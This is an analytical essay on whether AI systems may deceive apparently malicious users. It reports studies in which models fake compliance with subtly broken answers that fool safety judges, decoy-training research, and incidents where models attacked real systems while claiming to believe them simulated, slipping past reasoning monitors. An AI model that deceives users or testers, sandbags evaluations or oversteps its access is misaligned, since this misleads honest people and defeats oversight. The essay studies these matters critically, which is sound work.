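If the system gives every flagged user a false answer, it misleads more than ten honest people for each malicious one. The detector has a small error rate, but there are so many honest users that it still wrongly flags thousands of them. For the system to mislead no more honest people than malicious ones, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand honest users. If only 100 of the million users were malicious, a system with the same detector would mislead about a hundred honest people for each malicious one.

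A policy of refusing would affect the same 9,990 honest users, but they would know they had not received an answer. A nurse who asks what dose of a drug is dangerous and gets a refusal can look it up elsewhere, but if she gets a false number, she may use it. The 50 malicious users whom the detector misses get true answers under either policy.

These figures don't prove that false answers do more harm than good. If false answers saved a few lives that refusals would not, and honest users lost only an afternoon, someone who weighs reasons could still prefer the false answers. Those conditions might hold for some questions, but they are unlikely to hold for questions about drugs. The defender of false answers can also count only the crimes that a false answer would prevent and a refusal would not.

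The policy would also affect users who get true answers. If false alarms were spread evenly, an honest user would have a 1 per cent chance of getting a false answer. But a detector would flag people mostly for asking about subjects such as overdoses and stalking. If all 9,990 false alarms fell on 50,000 honest people who asked about these subjects, one in five of them would get a false answer. The other four would get true answers but have good reason to doubt them, on subjects where they may badly need the truth.

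The comparison with Shiffrin's neighbour fails here. A public permission to mislead would-be killers affects few honest people, but permission for an AI system to mislead anyone it suspects is more like letting doctors deny their patients' illnesses, because people with a legitimate need for the truth can no longer rely on what they are told.

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), language models argue about a plan to deceive users in order to influence a decision elsewhere. One response appeals to the "compartmentalized nature" of the model's existence, while another objects that trust in such a system "isn't compartmentalized; it's systemic". The objection seems right, because a user who learns that a system deceives some people cannot tell whether she is one of them.

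Keeping the policy secret would preserve people's trust for a while, but Shiffrin's answer to the careful liar would still apply. Trust that survives only because nobody has found out is misplaced. Secrecy might also last longer for an AI system than for a person. Evans and colleagues point out that a system could deceive the people who know least about a subject while telling experts the truth, so the people able to expose its falsehoods would never see them.

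### Deciding who is a wrongdoer

The householder in the traditional example can see a sword, but an AI system usually has only what the user has typed. A novelist or a frightened woman may use the same words as a stalker to ask how stalkers find addresses. Users can also lie about their purposes. For example, a stalker might say he is trying to find his kidnapped daughter.

Icard and colleagues show that whether a lie is permitted can depend on one judgement about the person asking. They consider one principle that allows dishonesty towards someone who does not deserve the truth, and another that allows it when the truth would have worse consequences. Both permit Pablo's lies to the interrogators. In a variant, the questioner is a good friend of Pablo's with a private motive to kill Ramon. They represent this by removing the statement that the questioner is a murderer by nature, without changing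 any rules. The first principle then forbids the lie, but the second still permits it.

If a real system used the first principle, anyone who could change its judgement of a user could change whether it was allowed to lie to her. An abuser might plant a message that made his victim look dangerous, and the system would then mislead her. Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that many attempts to manipulate language models already work by exploiting conflicts between norms such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An exception that let preventing harm override honesty would give manipulators another conflict to exploit.

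Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) gives a computer-checked proof of Korsgaard's idea that one may lie to a liar. Singh expressed Kant's Formula of Universal Law, as Korsgaard reads it, in a formal logic of obligation, and represented a maxim as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. Singh then used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the householder may lie to a murderer who hides his purpose.

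The proof is less helpful to Korsgaard than it appears. Singh supplies three common-sense assumptions based on her argument:

- the murderer believes what the householder tells him
- nobody believes a statement that he takes to be a lie
- when everyone follows a maxim, people come to expect it of one another

But according to a comment in the proof, these assumptions are too weak to generate a prohibition and therefore go unused. So the proof does not establish Korsgaard's point that the lie is permissible because the murderer is deceitful. Singh also notes that turning real situations into maxims is an open problem, which for an AI system includes working out whether the user is a murderer. Even if the argument succeeds, Korsgaard limits it to murderers who hide their purpose, so it does not cover the man looking for his former wife, who has announced his.

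A system could also use the permission to lie to liars against its own developers. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical system called Emma. To learn how she will behave after release, her developer has reason to give her the false impression during testing that she is already in use, and to leave her unsure after release whether the tests have ended. If people who deceive others may be deceived in return, Emma may lie to her testers. The tests are meant to show whether she is safe, and they would be much less useful if she thought she was free to lie in them.

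Shiffrin gives Emma less of an excuse. She rejects any "general permission to misrepresent based on the status and aims of our interlocutor", and the suspension she allows covers only information that it would be complicity to provide. Emma therefore could not rely on it merely because a developer had deceived her. But if she concluded that the developer planned to retrain her for some seriously wrong purpose, she could claim that an honest account of how she works would make her an accomplice. A person can misuse the complicity argument in the same way. But the developer is questioning Emma partly to find out whether her moral judgement is sound, and the suspension would let her rely on that judgement to mislead him.

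It may also be hard to teach a system to deceive only the right people. Vaugrante and colleagues (2026), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks*, found that models trained to deceive often became less safe in other ways, such as being more likely to produce hate speech. They were studying attacks, so carefully training a narrow exception might do less damage.

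### Whether publishing the policy would be enough

To meet Shiffrin's publicity condition, a developer could announce that its system sometimes gives false answers to people who seem to be planning serious crimes. One model for this is what Yudkowsky calls meta-honesty, which LessWrong's forum entry *Meta-Honesty* defines as trying to be honest about when one will not be honest. Its example is a person who says he would lie if an axe-wielding murderer came to his door and asked where a friend was. Yudkowsky's test, quoted by Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, is whether one would publicly defend the view that "unusually honest people should lie" in a given case. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest that if a truthfulness standard for AI allows some falsehoods, systems might have to be truthful about the broad contexts in which they may state them.

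Announcing the policy would let everyone, including people planning crimes, examine its justification, but it would not tell a user whether the policy applied to her. The disguised murderer knows that he is a murderer, so he can work out that he has no claim to a sincere answer. The nurse whom the detector has flagged has no criminal purpose, so she cannot tell that the system is treating her as if she did. She may read the policy, conclude that it does not apply to her, and trust the number she has received. If a user's criminal purpose is what justifies suspending the presumption of sincerity, the presumption still holds for the nurse, and on Shiffrin's account the system has lied to her, provided that it can lie at all.

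She might check by asking the system whether its answer was true. Evans and colleagues hope that users will do this, and they suggest asking whether a trusted third party would judge an earlier statement to be misleading. A system that gave flagged users false answers on purpose would then have to give them another one. It could decline to answer instead, but if it declined only for flagged users, they would know that the earlier answer was false. So it would have to decline for everyone, and then nobody could check its answers by questioning it.

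Malicious users would read the announcement too. A man who knows that the address may be false will look elsewhere, as he would after a refusal. In Kim and colleagues' economic model, customers know roughly how much a seller's chatbot exaggerates and discount its claims accordingly. That works for prices, which a buyer can adjust, but the man can only believe an address or ignore it. The more widely people know about the policy, the more likely he is to ignore it. So publishing the policy removes much of the advantage that false answers had over refusals, while keeping it secret violates the publicity condition.

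Shiffrin's objection to deceptive experiments in universities also counts against the policy, because millions of people consult AI systems as reference works. Someone who shares Greene's doubts about applying suspended contexts to institutions could still ask whether a particular exception has good enough safeguards.

Evans and colleagues consider an arrangement that might work, in which police use an untruthful AI system for undercover work under a court order. A judge would look at the evidence before the system said anything false, and could limit the order to particular suspects. This avoids most of the problem with the 9,990 honest users, although Shiffrin would still object to undercover work that involves pretending to help criminals. But no judge can issue an order in the middle of a conversation, so a chatbot would still have to refuse when a stranger says he means to kill his former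 wife and asks for her address.

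## What AI developers require and what models do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. Under both sets of rules, a chatbot should refuse to give the man his former wife's address and should not send him to the wrong street. Some models still give false answers to people who seem to mean harm, and some companies build systems to do this.

### Published rules on honesty

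Anthropic trains its model Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says Claude should almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including people who mean harm. The document also rules out white lies and true statements meant to mislead. This is stricter than Shiffrin, who excuses polite untruths, and Pruss, who would let a woman mislead her pursuer with a dropped handkerchief.

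The constitution's ban on lying is not quite absolute. Askell and colleagues leave lying off their short list of things Claude must never do, although they say it comes close to being on it. An extreme case could therefore justify a lie in principle, but they make no exception for malicious users.

The honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so Claude may argue a side on request or play a character in a story the user has set up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, groups these "performative assertions" (Anthropic's term) with the false statements that players of the board game Diplomacy agree to allow. These are all suspended contexts in Shiffrin's sense, and the listener knows it. The man asking for an address has not agreed to hear fiction, so the exemption does not cover a false answer to him.

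Claude may decline a request without giving its reasons, but it must make clear that it is not helping. Askell and colleagues consider it dishonest to give a deliberately worse answer while pretending otherwise, which rules out decoys. For doubtful requests, they ask Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. The same reasoning counted against giving false answers to everyone a detector flags.

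The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, prohibited them from misleading users by default, but users and developers could change that default for some purposes. For example, a user could ask for role-play, and a developer could give the model a persona with its own name and history. A refusal, with or without reasons, is compatible with this rule because it does not mislead anyone. A decoy presented as help would break the rule even if the user meant harm, because the rule had no exemption for such users.

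In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the rules in its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that definition, a model that pretends to help is dishonest about what it is doing, even if each sentence it writes is true.

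Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, which suggests that malicious users still have no special status. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which could easily include requests where honesty and preventing harm seem to conflict.

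Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026).

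Developers can also act against malicious users without lying to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas such as fraud and surveillance. The company shared what it learned with the authorities where appropriate, much like Shiffrin's neighbour going indoors to telephone the police. Such a report may come too late to protect the former wife, though, if the man finds her address elsewhere that afternoon.

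### Models that pretend to help

Some models mislead malicious users even though they could refuse. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that these models answer harmful requests with material that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors or would be harmless in practice. For example, someone who asked for a poison might get a confidently worded recipe that would not work.

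To find out which models prefer to do this, the researchers tested more than 80 models on a set of clearly harmful requests, according to Paper Notes, a site that summarises research papers. They told each model that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless at once and had to give up one. It could sacrifice helpfulness by refusing, harmlessness by complying, or honesty by pretending to comply. The prompt gave examples of each strategy and balanced arguments for all three. The model then wrote out its reasoning, named its choice and answered the request.

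Many leading models chose to pretend, but results varied widely even among models from the same company. xAI's Grok-3 almost never chose dishonesty, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did.

These models could always refuse, so they were like the neighbour who could go indoors but sends the murderer to the coast. The complicity argument alone does not support that choice. The experiment also doesn't show how often ordinary users receive decoys, because the prompt presented pretending as a reasonable strategy and showed the models how to do it. A model that had not been given the three options might simply refuse.

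Panfilov and colleagues could not explain the preference. They considered the method of training, whether the model reasons before it answers, and whether it tends to lie in general, but none of these explained it. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, but they were not clearly more willing to deceive. Across 41 models, the correlation between capability and willingness was 0.21, which could easily be chance.

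This unpredictability makes it hard to meet Shiffrin's publicity condition by announcing a policy. A developer cannot announce that its model deceives malicious users if it does not know whether it does, and what the developer learns about one model may not hold for the next.

The false answers also fool the people who test models for safety. A common test is to try to *jailbreak* a model, which means getting it to answer a request it should refuse. Testers usually have another program, called a judge, read the answers and count how many are harmful. Panfilov and colleagues gave convincing fakes to the judges in common use, and the fakes fooled all of them, including two designed to check whether an answer would help a criminal as well as whether the model had complied.

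A test that counts fake answers as successful attacks makes a model look more dangerous than it is. It can also make a weak attack method look powerful, so that a developer spends months defending against the wrong one. A human reader might do no better than the judge, because someone without training in chemistry cannot tell whether a chemical formula would work.

The tester here is an honest person who has to type what a murderer would type. A householder rarely meets such a tester, but an AI system meets them constantly, and its developer relies on them. If the models in this study habitually mislead apparent criminals, that is enough for them to mislead a tester who is pretending to be one. Unlike the hypothetical Emma, they need no grievance against their testers and no plan to hide anything from their developers.

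Panfilov and colleagues had more success when they examined the models' internal activity. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads this activity, on examples in which a model stated the same facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest. In three models whose internals are open to researchers, the probe flagged more than 99 per cent of the fake answers and fewer than 5 per cent of answers to ordinary requests.

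The probe might have been reacting to the harmful subject rather than the dishonesty. To check this, the researchers used mathematics problems with a harmful theme and known answers. The probe could still separate correct answers from deliberately wrong ones. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity along the direction the probe had learned. Without this change, the model gave deliberately wrong answers about 52 per cent of the time. Shifting the activity one way reduced this to 5 per cent, and shifting it the other way raised it to 96 per cent. This is good evidence that the probe had found something that affects whether the model deceives.

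So a developer could probably find out when its model was giving decoys. A program that read the model's written reasoning did about as well as the probe, because the models often stated there that they meant to deceive. But the user sees neither the internal activity nor, in many products, the full reasoning. An informed bystander could recognise the suspension, as the weaker reading of Shiffrin's publicity condition requires, but only if they worked for the developer or had its cooperation.

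### Decoys for when a refusal fails

Some researchers want to use decoys deliberately. Computer security has long used *honeypots*, fake targets that waste an attacker's time, and a false answer can serve the same purpose. Programs that search automatically for ways to jailbreak a model often rely on a judge to score whether each attempt succeeded. Panfilov and colleagues instructed a model to give decoys and ran such a program against it. The program settled on attacks that its judge scored as successful, but the probe classified 96 per cent of the answers as fake.

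They have reservations about the method. Decoys could give developers a false sense of security, and models might start lying about other subjects too, as some of the models that Vaugrante and colleagues trained to deceive did.

In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) use decoys in a more limited way. They train a model so that if someone defeats its safeguards, it is more likely to give a useless answer than a dangerous one. They start from the observation that once an attack gets through, the more harmful answers are often the more likely ones.

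A later version of the work, by Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026), covers three fairly small open models. For one of them, attacks succeeded slightly less often after the training, and people who read the answers from successful attacks found them less usable and often nonsensical. The researchers also released 5,000 decoys that most current judges mistake for harmful answers. In one example, a user asks how to write hate mail, and the model advises him to find invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays.

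Nobody would believe that advice, so it is more like a joke than like the householder's answer. It fools the automated judge but not the person who asked. A recipe with one subtle error is different, because the user may think he has what he wanted.

This kind of decoy is easier to excuse than the ones the models chose when they could have refused. The model gives it only after an attack has broken through its safeguards, when it can no longer refuse and would otherwise give a dangerous answer. That is close to Kant's condition that the speaker cannot stay silent.

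A jailbreak can also be better evidence of bad intent, since a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose is unlikely to add a string of characters designed to disable a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks are harder to tell apart from innocent requests. A novelist's request for a realistic villain can look much like a criminal's cover story, and if it gets past the safeguards, she may receive nonsense without knowing why.

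Anthropic's rule against pretending to help has no exception for cases where a model fails to refuse. A company could follow the rule and still reduce the danger by training the model to stop partway through an answer or to say that it will not continue. Simko and colleagues address cases where such defences have already failed. In those cases, it would be odd to prefer a working recipe to a useless one because the useless one was dishonest.

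### Machines that keep scammers talking

A few companies have built systems specifically to speak falsely to wrongdoers. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI voice that sounds like a lonely old woman. When fraudsters call, Daisy talks about knitting and family, and makes up bank details if they press for them. O2 said Daisy had kept callers on the line for up to 40 minutes. Apate.ai, which grew out of research at Macquarie University in Sydney, makes bots that play many different victims and gather information about how the scams work.

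The complicity argument covers very little of this. If a caller wants a real customer's account number, nobody may give it to him, so a false number might be excusable on the same ground as "He is not here". But Daisy has no account to protect. Her stories about her family conceal nothing the caller could use, and she could hang up. She resembles the householder who invents a dead brother, or who offers to help with the search while he waits for the police. Shiffrin forbids both, so her view implies that a person doing Daisy's job would be lying for most of the call.

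A defense of these systems therefore needs a broader argument. Weighing provides a simple one, since a fraudster who spends 40 minutes with Daisy cannot spend them with a potential victim. Scanlon's exception also seems to apply, because the caller has no good reason to want Daisy's life story. Under the forfeiture argument, he has lost his claim to honest conversation by pretending to be from the bank.

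Korsgaard's argument fits this case unusually well, because the fraudster conceals his purpose and Daisy would still work if every phone company had one. She might even work better, since a fraudster who suspects that any confused old woman may be a machine has to spend time checking and may give up on some real victims. O2 could therefore advertise Daisy widely without defeating her purpose, which is not true of a policy of giving false addresses.

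These systems are also less likely to deceive honest people, because few have an innocent reason to call a number that O2 has planted on the lists fraudsters use. The choice of number screens callers, whereas a chatbot would have to judge each one. The risk is greater if a phone company diverts suspicious calls to a bot, since a hospital calling from an unfamiliar number might then waste time talking to a bot it mistakes for a patient.

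Even when the caller really is a fraudster, one objection to deceiving him is that he may be acting under coercion. Criminal groups in south-east Asia hold trafficked workers captive and force them to run scams. Such a worker has forfeited much less than his captors have, and they may punish him for an unproductive day. He may also be looking for somebody who will believe that he needs help. Shiffrin's concern for keeping a channel open is persuasive here, and a system could respect it by ending the pretence if a caller said that he was a prisoner. Fraudsters would soon learn to say so, but the system would lose only the rest of one call.

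Anthropic's rules would not allow the general version of Claude to play Daisy. The caller did not set up the role-play, and if he sincerely asked whether he was talking to a machine, Claude could not deny being one. Someone who approves of Daisy can still support that rule for a system that millions of people consult, and leave the deception to a separate system that only fraudsters are likely to reach.

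### How well models judge their situation

A planted phone number makes it easy to tell who is calling, but in an ordinary conversation the model has to decide for itself whether it is facing a wrongdoer. There is strong evidence that models can misjudge their circumstances. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because the tests were set up incorrectly.

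The models had been told, in effect, that they were in a suspended context. An attack inside a simulation harms nobody, much as a threat on stage frightens nobody in the cast. Nobody told the models that the suspension had ended, so they had to work it out from what they saw.

Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, saw plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real but kept writing that they were simulated. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent of its actions.

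So the model could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently once it had committed to a plan. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The company also edited the record at the point where the model was about to commit to the plan, to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from using its original route.

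The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model carefully tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica, but stopped when it discovered its error. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target.

In July, Anthropic misread what had happened, largely accepting the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. Two months later, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based on what they wrote. Anyone who wants to excuse a model's false answer because it sincerely believed the user was a murderer would have the same difficulty establishing what the model believed.

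According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, several companies and researchers have shown that leading models can reliably tell tests from real use. This conflicts less than it may seem to with the finding about Mythos 5, because the isolated copies also judged well and the model went wrong when it had a task to finish.

These incidents involved hacking, not lying, and the models had instructions to attack something and were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a repeat of the Mythos 5 scenario, which this time really was a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

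It is also unclear which way the bias would run in a conversation. The models favoured whatever let them continue with their task. A chatbot's task is usually to help, so it might be too ready to believe a stalker who says he is looking for his kidnapped daughter. The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* reports that attackers exploited this kind of trust in a 2025 espionage campaign, tricking Claude with extended role-play. But a model that had already given a user one false answer might favour continuing the deception and read her protests as further signs of guilt, as Mythos 5 took outside security scanners for scripted parts of the exercise.

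A developer could have a second model approve each false answer before the user sees it. Anthropic tested something similar when it checked whether new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterward, would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.
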